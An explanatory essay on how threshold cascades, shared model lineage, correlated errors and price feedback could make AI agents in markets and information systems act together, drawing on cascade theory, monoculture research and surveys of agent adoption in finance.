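# Threshold Cascades Among AI Agents in Markets and Information Systems

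## Cascades, thresholds and the AI agents now in use

A threshold cascade is a chain of actions in which each action pushes more participants past the point where they act too. Economists and sociologists have long used the idea to explain bank runs, riots and fads. It now also applies to AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to take actions, such as placing an order or removing a post, with little or no human approval of each one. Many of these agents run on the same few models, take in the same prices and headlines, and respond to one another's actions. Researchers and financial supervisors want to know when such agents will suddenly all take the same action, and whether this is more likely when their models have a common origin.

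Suppose a thousand agents hold the same asset. The price falls 3%, and within a minute 200 of them sell. The other 800 might now sell too, for different reasons.

If 200 agents sell a company's stock and another 800 sell soon after, all 1,000 may be reacting to the same news. For example, the company may have cut its profit forecast, with the headline reaching every agent through one data feed. The first 200 sold earlier only because they had faster connections, and the other 800 would have sold even if they couldn't see anyone else's trades. This is a common shock, a signal that reaches many agents at once and makes them act together without observing one another.

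AI agents may share a disposition, meaning a tendency to respond to the same news in the same way. An agent can treat a 3% fall as a reason to cut losses or as a chance to buy cheaply, and the news alone does not determine which. But if a thousand agents all run on one model that tends to cut losses, most of them will sell.

The selling is a cascade only if early sales trigger later ones. The early sales may push the price lower or show up in a feed of recent trades, and agents that would have held at 3% then sell because others have sold.

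Some notation helps distinguish common shocks, shared dispositions and cascades. Agent *i*'s action is *a*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ, *x*), where *s*ᵢ is what the agent receives from the outside world, *x* is what other agents have done, and *f*ᵢ is the rule that turns both into an action. A common shock makes the *s*ᵢ equal, a shared disposition makes the *f*ᵢ alike, and a cascade requires *f*ᵢ to depend on *x*. All three can operate at the same time, and a shared disposition has no effect until a signal arrives.

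Whatever the cause of a sell-off, an exchange's records look much the same, with a thousand sell orders in a few minutes. The sequence of trades does not identify the cause, because agents with unequal connection speeds produce a staggered series that resembles a chain reaction. A price fall is also ambiguous, since it reflects both news about the asset and other agents' selling. Finding the cause requires an experiment that changes one thing, such as hiding other agents' trades or running half the agents on a different model.

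The remedy also depends on why the agents sell together. If bad news has lowered the asset's worth, a joint sale is roughly how a market should respond, and a trading halt only postpones it. If each sale prompts the next, a halt can stop the cascade by breaking that link. A halt does less when the agents share a disposition, because they return after the pause with the same leaning. Variety among models would help in that case, but it would not stop a cascade among agents that differ in everything except their readiness to follow sellers.

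### Thresholds and tipping points

An agent's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before it does. In a market, an agent often responds to others' trades through their effect on the price. Suppose every 100 sales lower the price by half a percentage point, so the 200 early sales deepen the price fall from 3% to 4%. Suppose also that the other 800 agents have sell limits spread evenly between falls of 3% and 19%, or 50 agents per percentage point. The extra point triggers 50 sales, which lower the price by another quarter of a point and trigger 12 or 13 more. The chain ends after about 67 sales, not counting the early 200.

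If all 800 instead have the same limit of exactly 4%, they all sell and the fall reaches 8%. With 199 early sellers instead of 200, the price would fall by slightly less than 4% and none of the 800 would sell. This population's tipping point, the lowest level of initial action that causes a cascade through most of it, is therefore 200 early sellers.

This is the main reason to suspect that shared models matter for cascades. They could give agents similar thresholds where these would otherwise vary. The same arithmetic also gives a reason for doubt. If every agent's limit were 10%, the 200 early sales would trigger no others, whereas some followed when the limits varied. Similarity pushes the outcome toward all or nothing, depending on where the common threshold lies.

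Herding means following others' choices in place of one's own information. It is narrower than a cascade, because an agent with a fixed sell limit can take part in a cascade without inferring anything about what other sellers might know. Model lineage is the base model, developer, training data or training methods that models have in common. In a monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same model or on very similar ones. Two products from rival firms can share a lineage if both firms adapted the same base model, so counting brand names may overstate the variety of models.

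Writers on financial risk often treat these ideas as one. *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), a private body of market participants, uses a single heading, "model commonality", for flaws that spread through similar training data, for herding, and for learning methods that synchronise what systems do. In her speech *Agents of change* (2026), Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned about agents that "respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers". Agents with a shared disposition can do this when they receive a common signal, without observing one another. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank's November assessment covered both agents that respond to similar information and agents that interact across institutions.

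### How the agents decide

Most of the newer agents use a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a review of 185 studies, describes the usual design as a loop. The agent gathers prices, news and charts, retrieves notes on its earlier trades, reasons about what to do, proposes an action, and turns it into an order within set risk limits. It then records the result of the trade in its memory.

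At the reasoning step, the model receives text called its context. This includes the prompt, which contains the deployer's standing instructions, such as to manage a portfolio and keep losses under 10%. The rest is the day's data and whatever the agent has retrieved from memory. The model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, and the software typically draws one at random according to those probabilities. This repeats until the answer is complete. Ordinary code then converts an answer such as "sell 40%" into an order.

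Two copies of one model with the same context therefore have the same odds of giving each answer, though they will not always give the same one. This randomness protects a market less than one might expect, because individual variations mostly cancel out across many agents. If a context gives a 90% chance of selling, a thousand copies that draw independently will almost always produce between 870 and 930 sales. Differences in prompts, holdings and memories can have a larger effect because they change the odds themselves. Other agents' behaviour can also change the odds, since a lower price or a line about heavy selling in the context can shift a model from probably holding to probably selling.

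Q-learning works without language. It is a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of what each action pays in each situation. In its basic form the program stores a table with one number, *Q*(*s*, *a*), for every situation *s* and action *a*. It usually takes the action with the highest number, and now and then a random one in case something better exists. After each step it revises the entry it has just used:

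*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

Here *r* is the payoff just received, *s*′ is the situation that followed, and the maximum is the best estimate in the table for that new situation. The number γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later payoffs, and α sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. If α is 0.1, the old estimate is 10 and the term in brackets is 4, the new estimate is 9.4.

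Language-model agents and Q-learning agents acquire their tendencies differently, which matters for joint action. A language-model agent's tendencies come from training, so copies can act alike from their first day in a market. A Q-learning agent typically starts with a blank table and learns from payoffs, which depend on what its rivals do. Such agents can become alike, or adapt to one another, without sharing a model. At the panel in the Atlanta Fed's *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026), the finance professor Thierry Foucault described an experiment in which self-learning algorithms set prices for an asset. The algorithms typically settled before they reached the most competitive prices, and Foucault's team found their behaviour easy to describe but very hard to predict.

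FMSB describes a hypothetical case of this type, in which two corporate bond dealers independently deploy agents that use reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning. If the two strategies have a similar structure, both agents may stop quoting prices after the same event, just when the market needs them. An agent may also mistake a price movement caused by its own trades for a new signal and trade more aggressively. This feedback loop involves only one agent, so adding a second model supplier would not prevent it.

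### What agents do in late 2026

The most detailed figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth in a series of surveys that the Bank runs with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms replied and 105 completed the full questionnaire, which included the detailed questions about agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed what they called AI agents, and another 14% planned to within a year.

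Fewer firms used agents that had more freedom to act. All of the 80% used agents to support human decisions. About 46% had systems that could execute actions within predefined rules, and 22% had systems that needed human approval for certain actions. Only 2%, about two firms, had agents at the time that could start and carry out actions with limited human involvement. No more than 9% used agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, or expected to in the coming year. Productivity tools and coding assistants were the most common types of agent.

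An industry survey seems to contradict this. CIO Dive reported that the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, found in June that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. The most likely explanation is that "autonomy" means different things in the two surveys. A system that executes actions within fixed rules might well count as autonomous in one but not the other. A decision-support tool does not meet the stricter definition of an AI agent used above, because a person still takes the action.

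FMSB found in February that, in trading, firms mostly use AI in small modules of larger systems, to forecast prices or volumes or to choose a trading venue, with human supervision and separate limits on orders. As far as FMSB knew, generative AI, the class that includes language models, was not trading directly anywhere. In its example of a currency dealer, a language model turns news into a measure of market mood and is several steps removed from any order, partly because it is slow. In July, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) likewise reported that trading firms use more autonomous systems mainly for research, coding support and surveillance. Breeden made the same point in a June speech, but its footnote leads back to the FMSB review, so the speech and the review count as one piece of evidence. FMSB relied on discussions with its own members, who have some interest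 in showing that existing controls are enough.

Reports from November also describe limited autonomy. *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) reports that nearly half of surveyed firms have generative AI in production. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a Financial Times story relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). The human traders in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) also think agentic trading is far off, though their own jobs are at stake.

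This evidence concerns established firms and may not hold elsewhere. At the Atlanta Fed panel in May, the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called AI's presence in markets still relatively small, but said adaptive AI-written trading programs already compete on Kalshi and Polymarket, where people bet on events. He also described a simulation in which the market began to move in step once such programs made up about 6% of it. His account of this experimental work was informal, so the number deserves little weight, but the simulation does show why low adoption alone cannot rule out a cascade.

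Shopping is at an earlier stage. Breeden said in June that consumers and merchants had mainly used agents for recommendations, with humans still completing the purchase, while technology and payment companies were working to automate that step. The FCA's *The Mills Review* predicts that consumers will soon have agents acting for them. Automatic action is much older in content moderation. For years, large platforms have let classifiers, which are models that score a post against a rule, remove material without a human decision on each item. The evidence on agents that post is mostly anecdotal. Kedrosky told the Atlanta Fed audience that it is often unclear whether financial tips on social media come from people.

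An AI that only gives advice carries different risks from one that acts. If a thousand investors ask the same chatbot whether to sell, they may all get the same answer, and the model's disposition then reaches the market through their trades. But some investors will ignore the advice and others will act on it late, which makes a cascade smaller and slower, though the advice still leans the same way for everyone. Similarly, if many dealers took a mood signal like the currency dealer's from one model, that model's disposition would reach all their trading systems as a common shock, even if no language model placed an order.

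### What each kind of evidence can establish

Surveys record what firms say they permit and plan, but they cannot show how the agents would behave in a panic. Threshold theory gives the exact outcome for a given spread of thresholds, as in the arithmetic above, but the thresholds of real agents have to come from another source.

Tests of how similar models are measure shared disposition. Giving fifty models the same questions separately, for example, can show that they make the same mistakes, but not whether any of them would follow the others. Experiments on groups of agents can show this because the researcher controls what enters each agent's context and can run the same case twice, with and without the other agents' choices visible. The difference between the two runs is the effect of observing others. This effect may not carry over to agents with real money, longer memories and different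 prompts.

Trading tests need particular care. Of the 185 studies in the review by Xia and colleagues, 80 evaluated trades produced by an agent in backtests, simulations, benchmarks or live markets, and only 47 of those reported explicit transaction costs. An ordinary backtest replays historical prices, so the agent's own sales cannot move them. It can suggest whether a strategy would have made money, but it cannot produce a cascade, however many agents take part. In simulated markets, prices do respond to trades, and the results depend on the pricing rule and the mix of traders the researcher chose. Pricing experiments with learning algorithms can show agents settling into joint behaviour that nobody programmed, usually after a very large number of repetitions.

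Automated trading crashes, such as the flash crash of 2010, involved real money and real losses, which laboratory experiments lack. But the programs mostly followed fixed rules, and investigators had to reconstruct the causes from order records. They could not rerun the day with the other traders' orders hidden.

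## Threshold theory for populations of similar agents

In the example of the thousand sellers, the spread of the other agents' limits determined whether the early sales triggered a few more sales or all the rest. The sociologist Granovetter (1978) worked out the general rule in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. His main example was a riot. The police are less likely to catch any one rioter in a large crowd, so a cautious person who would never break the first window may still join fifty rioters.

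Let *F*(*x*) be the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower. If a share *r*(*t*) has joined by time *t*, everyone whose threshold is at or below *r*(*t*) joins by the next step:

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*))

The process stops at the first level where *r* = *F*(*r*). At that level, the people already rioting are exactly those whose thresholds are at or below *r*.

In Granovetter's example of a riot, 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and this continues until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first window still breaks, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends there. Granovetter imagined newspapers blaming a crowd of radicals in the first case and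 a lone troublemaker in the second, though the crowds are almost identical. He concluded that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". For the same reason, a sell-off among AI agents is weak evidence that the agents were prone to panic.

Who happens to turn up can matter as much. Granovetter imagined crowds of 100 forming at random in a city where thresholds have this same even spread. About 37% of the crowds contain nobody with threshold 0 and stay calm. Another 14% contain one person with threshold 0 and nobody with threshold 1, so they produce a single rioter. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes outcomes less sensitive to such accidents, and therefore more predictable. This can happen when somebody acts slightly early and bridges a gap in the thresholds.

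An even spread of thresholds is a special case, so Granovetter also tried a bell curve, again with 100 people, with an average threshold of 25. He kept the average fixed and increased the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the thresholds vary. The final number of rioters rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. At that spread, about two people have thresholds of zero or below, and just enough people have slightly higher thresholds to keep the chain going. As the spread increases further, the number of rioters declines towards 50, because more people have thresholds too high for a crowd of 100 to reach.

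### What similarity changes

Agents that share a model may have less varied thresholds, which reverses Granovetter's experiment. If the average threshold is well above zero, shrinking the spread removes both the low-threshold agents that would start a cascade and the high-threshold holdouts that would limit it. Small triggers then set off cascades less often, but the cascades that do start spread to almost everyone.

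A logistic curve, which is S-shaped, shows how this works:

*F*(*r*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*r* − 0.3)))

Half of the agents act once 30% of the population is acting. The steepness *k* measures how tightly the thresholds cluster around that midpoint. Solving *r* = *F*(*r*) for several values of *k* gives the following results.

| Steepness *k* | Share acting in the quiet state | Tipping point | Share acting after a cascade |
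|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | almost 0 | 28% | nearly 100% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 24% | nearly 100% |
| 12 | 4.5% | 16% | nearly 100% |
| 8 | no quiet state | none needed | 99.6% |
| 3 | no quiet state | none needed | 83% |

At steepness 20, a disturbance that moves 20% of the agents dies away, while one that moves 25% grows until nearly everyone is acting. At steepness 8, the population tips without any disturbance. About 8% of the agents act even when nobody else does, and their action brings the total to 15%, then 23%, 37%, 63% and 93%. The quiet state disappears at steepness below about 11.

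The 24% counts every agent acting at one moment, including followers. It applies to a brief push, after which the pushed agents go back to following their own thresholds. If outside news makes some agents sell permanently, about 11% is enough, because followers gradually bring the total to 24%.

Similarity therefore protects a population against small, scattered triggers, but it offers less protection when the trigger comes from something the agents share. Suppose one company's model runs a quarter of the agents in a market, and a misleading headline makes that model sell. Those agents alone exceed the 24% tipping point, and the cascade can then spread to agents that run on other models. If the same agents misread headlines rarely and independently, a quarter of the market would almost never sell at once.

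### When agents see only some of the others

Granovetter's equation describes a crowd in which everyone sees everyone else. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) studies agents that each watch a few neighbours and act once a certain fraction of them have acted. If that fraction is 18%, an agent with five neighbours acts as soon as one of them does, because one in five is 20%, while an agent with six neighbours waits for two. Watts calls an agent "vulnerable" if a single neighbour can make it act.

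In a large, sparse network, two early actors rarely have a neighbour in common. A small trigger can therefore spread only from one vulnerable agent to the next. Watts showed that it can grow into a cascade through a sizeable part of the network if

Σ *k*(*k* − 1) *v*ₖ *p*ₖ > *z*

In this condition, *k* is a number of neighbours, not a steepness, and *z* is the average number of neighbours. *p*ₖ is the share of agents with *k* neighbours, and *v*ₖ is the fraction of those agents that are vulnerable. The left side divided by *z* is the average number of new links that open up for each link the action has already crossed. The chain can keep growing if this number is above one.

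If every agent has four neighbours and a threshold of 18%, the left side is 12 and the right side is 4, so a single actor can start a large cascade. If every agent has six neighbours instead, none is vulnerable, so the left side is zero. Agents with the same threshold and the same number of neighbours are therefore either all vulnerable to a single actor or all safe from one.

Large cascades are very rare near the highest level of connectivity that allows them. Watts ran 1,000 trials on networks of 1,000 agents with an average of 6.14 neighbours. Nearly every trigger died out quickly, but one spread through the entire system. Someone who saw only the other 999 trials would have thought the network stable, and a long period without large cascades could mislead observers of AI agents in the same way.

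Watts also found that more varied thresholds made large cascades possible in more networks, which agrees with the table above. More variation in the number of neighbours had the opposite effect, because agents with few neighbours adopt an action easily but can pass it on to few others. The effect of diversity on stability therefore depends on whether agents differ in their thresholds or in their number of neighbours.

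Agents adopt some behaviours only after seeing several others adopt them. *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) gives risky protests and unproven technologies as examples. Thresholds of 1 in 8 and 6 in 48 are the same fraction, but the first requires one source and the second requires six. A rumour can spread through a single long tie, which connects distant parts of a network, but a behaviour that requires more than one source may need several such ties. In the paper's simplest network, a ring in which everyone has four neighbours, a behaviour that requires two sources needs three ties between the same two neighbourhoods. In simulations of larger networks, replacing a few local ties with random ones did not speed up the spread of such behaviours, and replacing too many stopped it.

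Waiting for confirmation from several sources may give AI agents less protection from distant disturbances if they sometimes act without it. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) reports that long ties speed up the spread when agents sometimes act below their thresholds. Language-model agents usually sample their answers at random, so they fit this noisy model better than one with strict thresholds.

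Network models suit agents that share posts or deal with a few counterparties. Traders that watch one public price are closer to the crowd in Granovetter's model, because they all see the effect of every sale in that price.

### Following others for their information

A threshold describes when an agent follows others, but not why. One reason is that the others may know something it doesn't. Two papers from 1992 showed that following for this reason can be sensible for each individual and still lead the whole group to the wrong choice. The economist Abhijit Banerjee wrote one, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch wrote the other, *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades*. In an information cascade, an agent's best choice is the same whatever its own information suggests.

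Suppose agents decide one after another whether to buy a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each agent has a private clue that is right 70% of the time. It also sees the earlier agents' choices, but not their clues. An agent that finds buying and not buying equally attractive tosses a coin.

The first agent has a good clue and buys, and so does the second. The third has a bad clue, but it can infer that the first agent's clue was good and that the second agent's probably was. It therefore puts the chance that the product is good at 57% and buys too. It would also have bought with a good clue, so the fourth agent learns nothing new from its purchase. The fourth agent and every agent after it are in the same position as the third.

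*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) gives the probability that such a cascade settles on the right choice as *p*(*p* + 1) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)], where *p* is the accuracy of each agent's clue. When *p* is 0.7, this is about 75%, only slightly better than the 70% an agent would get alone. If agents could see one another's clues as well as their choices, later agents would almost always be right.

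Information cascades are also fragile because they rest on little evidence. If a public test with 70% accuracy now suggests that the product is bad, the next agent with a bad clue will stop buying. A corrective announcement could therefore work well against this kind of cascade.

The theory treats the private clues as independent, so a shared model changes the calculation. If the first two agents are copies of one model that read the same review, their purchases reflect only one clue. A third agent with an independent bad clue should put the odds at 50%. If it treats the two purchases as independent, it will buy too, with more confidence than the evidence supports.

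Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that information cascades typically do not occur when agents can adjust their actions in small steps, because each adjustment still reveals some private information. An agent that can choose between selling 38% and 41% of a holding reveals more than one that can only keep or remove a post. Banerjee's model is an exception because its agents choose from a continuous range but are rewarded only for the exact right answer, so copying someone else is better than a near miss. Trading agents that choose their own order sizes may therefore be less prone to information cascades than moderation agents, though other traders often see only the price, which hides much of the information in individual orders.

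### Runs and games with two equilibria

Agents may also follow others because others' actions change the payoff from their own choice. Suppose a fund offers investors $100 today or $110 next month. If more than 40% of them leave today, the fund must sell assets in a hurry, and those who stay will get only $50. Each investor should therefore do what they expect the others to do. Everyone staying and everyone leaving are both equilibria, meaning that no investor could gain by being the only one to choose differently. Economists call this a coordination game. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, Thomas Schelling's work on critical mass, from about the same time as Granovetter's, found that such systems can have several equilibria. Its suggested applications included bank runs.

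In this example, staying is better only if the chance of a mass exit is below one in six, the point at which the possible $10 gain and the possible $50 loss balance. Expecting others to leave can be enough to make investors leave, even if they have not seen anyone do so.

A run on a fund by copies of one model therefore doesn't require a cascade. If the model tends to predict that other investors will withdraw, every copy may withdraw after the first ambiguous headline. If it tends to predict that they will stay, every copy may stay, which benefits them all. Economists have begun to test which outcome occurs by having language models play a redemption game.

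In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) use a game in which institutions choose whether to run or stay. They argue that AI amplifies weaknesses the financial system already has, including heavy borrowing, shortages of cash and a lack of transparency. Each institution that runs gives the others more reason to run. AI's better information processing can bring an institution to that point sooner, and common data can bring many institutions there together. AI's speed also leaves less time for a central bank to lend or calm investors before the cash runs out.

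Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that crises become faster and more severe, but not necessarily more frequent, because in their model the likelihood of a crisis also depends directly on how effective the authorities are. The speed argument is the most convincing part, because automated systems can move money faster than committees can meet. The effect of better information is less clear. It should hasten a run on an insolvent fund but could reassure investors in a sound one, though they may still run if they expect others to. The paper derives its results from assumed payoffs, so it cannot establish how actual AI agents form those expectations.

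A run is also harder to reverse than an information cascade, because good news can stop agents from copying a mistaken purchase but cannot undo the losses from a fund's hurried asset sales. Lending the fund cash early would reduce its need to make those sales.

### Which assumptions hold for AI agents

Granovetter gave each person a fixed threshold for acting, whereas a language-model agent acts with some probability. Researchers can still apply cascade theory if they measure that probability. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) measured it for one small model and found that the theory then predicted the tipping points of simulated populations, but only when they accounted for how many contacts each agent had.

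Frequent decisions are a bigger problem. The logistic curve can describe agents with different fixed thresholds, or identical agents that each act with probability *F*(*r*). Both versions give the same table if agents can reverse their choices, but not if an action is final.

Suppose copies of one model decide every minute whether to sell, using the steepness-20 odds, and never buy back. Each copy starts with a 0.25% chance of selling per minute, but sales accumulate and raise the odds for the remaining copies. If each copy draws independently, about 10% have sold on average after 19 minutes, 36% after 24 and 84% after 25. If the agents instead had fixed thresholds with the same spread, only 0.3% would ever sell without an outside push. A population of identical agents can therefore look safe in a one-time test but still tip without an outside push when the agents make the same decision repeatedly.

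Thresholds can also shift all at once, because a model developer can update every copy in a day, whereas a human crowd rarely changes its mind that quickly. If an update lowers the midpoint of the steepness-20 curve from 30% to 20%, the tipping point drops from 24% to about 7%. At a midpoint of 19%, the quiet state disappears. Testers who compared the old and new versions one agent at a time might see only a modest change.

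Differences in prompts, holdings and memories could give agents that run on the same model different thresholds. One fund may tell its agent to sell after a 5% loss, while another may allow 20%. Researchers would need to measure how similar the agents' thresholds remain despite such differences. That similarity may change under stress if many firms' instructions contain the same loss limit.

The threshold model assumes that people only ever join, and of its assumptions this one fits markets least well. Every sale needs a buyer, and a lower price may attract agents that were waiting for a bargain. Such buyers can stop a cascade that would spread through the whole population under the threshold equation. Whether they do depends on how far each sale moves the price and how strongly other agents react to that move.

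## Shared errors and price feedback

Two quantities determine how large a joint move becomes. One is the correlation between the agents' errors, which sets the size of the initial move because errors that differ between agents mostly cancel out. The other is the loop gain, which is how much further the agents' reactions move the price for each unit it has already moved.

### Why shared errors do not average out

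Agents can act alike without making a mistake. Suppose a stock trades at $100 and is worth $120. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So et al., 2026) splits each agent's action into a corrective part, here the buying that closes the $20 gap, and a residual, which is everything else, such as a reaction to a recent trend. The market becomes more accurate when agents correct the price together, but residuals that point the same way are dangerous.

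Let each of *N* agents have a residual with variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between any two of them. The variance of the average is the sum of all variances and covariances, divided by *N*². There are *N* variances of σ² and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances of ρσ², so

Var(average) = [*N*σ² + *N*(*N* − 1)ρσ²] / *N*² = (1 − ρ)σ² / *N* + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as more agents join, but the second does not depend on *N*, so the variance of the average cannot fall below it. At a correlation of 0.3, this lower bound is 30% of a single agent's variance.

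The average of independent agents would have a variance of σ² divided by their number. Setting that equal to the variance above gives the effective number of independent decision-makers:

*N*eff = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

For 1,000 agents at a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is 1,000 / 300.7, or about 3.3. Ten such agents count as about 2.7. A million still count as about 3.3, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ. Even a correlation of 0.05 reduces 1,000 agents to about 20.

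*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) takes this formula from Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling and applies it to AI judges, models that grade other models' answers. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges with an average error correlation of about 0.21 counted as 3.5 independent ones. According to *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), the formula gives the exact variance ratio only if all the judges' errors have the same variance.

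A bigger limitation is that the effective number does not determine how often a population tips. Suppose each of 1,000 agents sells by mistake on 1% of days. If the mistakes are independent, about 10 agents sell on a typical day, far below the 24% tipping point in the steepness-20 example. Now suppose the agents can also use a shared reading of the news, which is wrong on 1% of days too. If they all use it on the same 30% of days, and their own readings otherwise, the correlation between their mistakes is 0.3 and all 1,000 sell by mistake on 0.3% of days. If instead each agent independently has a 55% chance of using it each day, the correlation is again 0.3, but about 550 agents sell by mistake on 1% of days. Both populations have an effective number of 3.3, but the second passes the tipping point about three times as often.

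### What a mix of model families can do

Using several model families removes only part of the correlation between agents. Ross and colleagues divide the residual into a part shared by all agents, a part shared only within a family, and a part unique to each agent. If these make up 30%, 20% and 50% of the variance, the correlation is 0.5 between two agents from the same family and 0.3 between two from different families.

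A large population from a single family then has an effective number of 1 / 0.5 = 2.0. With four families of equal size, a quarter of all pairs come from the same family, so the average correlation is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.35, and the effective number rises only to about 2.9. Even with an unlimited number of families, it would reach only 3.3. If 80% of the agents come from one of four families and the rest are split among the other three, the effective number is 2.3.

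The component that all agents share can come entirely from outside their models. In the market that Ross and colleagues simulated, it came mainly from identical starting portfolios, which made agents run out of cash or stock at similar times. A deployer could reduce this shared component without changing any model.

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, derives a similar formula for AI investment advisers but adds variation from each client's own circumstances. Kohli assumes that these circumstances account for 40% of the variation in agents' views, and uses market shares in which one company has about 80% of chatbot use. The effective number is then 2.0, and perfect diversity among providers would raise it to 3.5. If clients' circumstances instead accounted for 80% of the variation, with the providers unchanged, the effective number would be about 6. By this arithmetic, personal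 context adds more independence than a choice of vendors, provided that agents use it.

### A better model that leaves both firms worse off

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that competition can push firms to choose the same model, even though choosing different models could protect them from shared errors. In the paper's setup, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator, whose errors are independent of those of the other firm's evaluator, or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the candidate it ranks highest among those still available.

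Suppose one candidate is worth 10 to either firm and the others are worth nothing. A human evaluator ranks the strong candidate first 50% of the time, and the algorithm does so 70% of the time. Otherwise, each ranks that candidate last. A firm's expected gain is then as follows.

| | Rival uses a human | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a human | 3.75 | 3.25 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 5.25 | 3.50 |

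The algorithm is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both firms adopt it and gain 3.50 each, less than the 3.75 each would have gained with human evaluators. Two independent evaluators both miss the strong candidate only 25% of the time, whereas the algorithm misses them for both firms 30% of the time. The firms' combined gain is highest, at 8.5, when one uses the algorithm and the other a human evaluator, but the firm with the human evaluator would then want to switch.

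Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem gives two conditions under which this can happen. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the top candidate, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. Second, a firm that hires second must do better when its rival used a less accurate ranking. If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose, even though they would hire better people if neither used it.

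The conditions do not always hold. In one standard model of ranking errors, sharing a ranking makes no difference, and in another it can help. Kleinberg and Raghavan also calculated only small losses. In an example with two firms the loss was about 4%, and in one with three firms the average gain fell from 0.552 to 0.551. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that firms choosing freely always achieve at least half of the best possible total, as long as each source of advice is more likely to rank two candidates correctly than incorrectly.

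Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose, partly because human evaluators also share biases, so their judgments are not fully independent either. A single algorithm can also average many separate estimates, and in their simulations such an algorithm led to better hires than separate algorithms did. This answers the objection about accuracy better than the one about cascades, because all users of an averaged model still share its errors, even though it makes fewer of them.

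The hiring model contains no chain reaction, so its losses come from shared errors alone and occur on ordinary days. It applies most directly where only one user can take each opportunity, which isn't true of a widely traded stock. Its main lesson for markets is that each firm may have good reason to choose the most accurate model available, even if all of them would do better with more variety.

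### How a price fall feeds on itself

Suppose a shared error lowers a price by 1%, and agents react by selling enough to lower it by another *g*%. That second fall causes a third of *g*²%, and so on:

Total move = initial move × (1 + *g* + *g*² + …) = initial move / (1 − *g*)

The last step works because multiplying the sum in brackets by the loop gain, *g*, removes only its first term, the 1. A gain of 0.5 turns a 1% fall into a 2% fall, a gain of 0.8 turns it into 5%, and a gain of 0.95 turns it into 20%. At a gain of 1 or more, the sum grows without limit.

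A high gain also makes the fall last longer. At a gain of 0.5, the initial fall and the first three rounds of selling make up 94% of the total. At 0.95, it takes 13 rounds of selling to reach half the total. A trading halt that comes early enough can therefore prevent more of the fall when the gain is high.

Kohli derives the gain as the product of the reacting agents' market share, how much they sell when the price falls, and how far their sales move the price. Suppose the agents hold 10% of the market and sell 2% of their holdings, or 0.2% of the market, for each 1% fall in price. If selling 1% of the market lowers the price by 2.5%, those sales lower it by 0.5%, so the gain is 0.5. The gain is 0.8 at a market share of 16%, 0.95 at 19%, and 1 at 20%. Increasing the agents' share from 16% to 19% would therefore quadruple the damage from the same initial error.

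Leverage raises the feedback gain because losses force a borrower to sell. A fund with $100 of its own money and $200 of borrowed money holds $300 of stock, three times its own money. A 1% fall in the stock's price costs the fund $3, leaving it with $97 of its own money and $297 of stock. To return to a ratio of three, it must sell $6 of stock, about 2% of its holdings. A fund with a ratio of five would have to sell about 4%, which would double the gain.

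Stop-loss rules sell once a loss reaches a set limit, so the gain depends on how many limits lie just below the current price. In the earlier example with evenly spread limits, each point of decline led to a further quarter of a point. The gain was therefore 0.25, and the formula gives the same total as before, 50 / (1 − 0.25), or about 67 sales. When all 800 agents had a limit of 4%, the gain was zero until the fall reached 4% and far above 1 at that point, so anyone measuring it on a calm day would have found a gain of zero.

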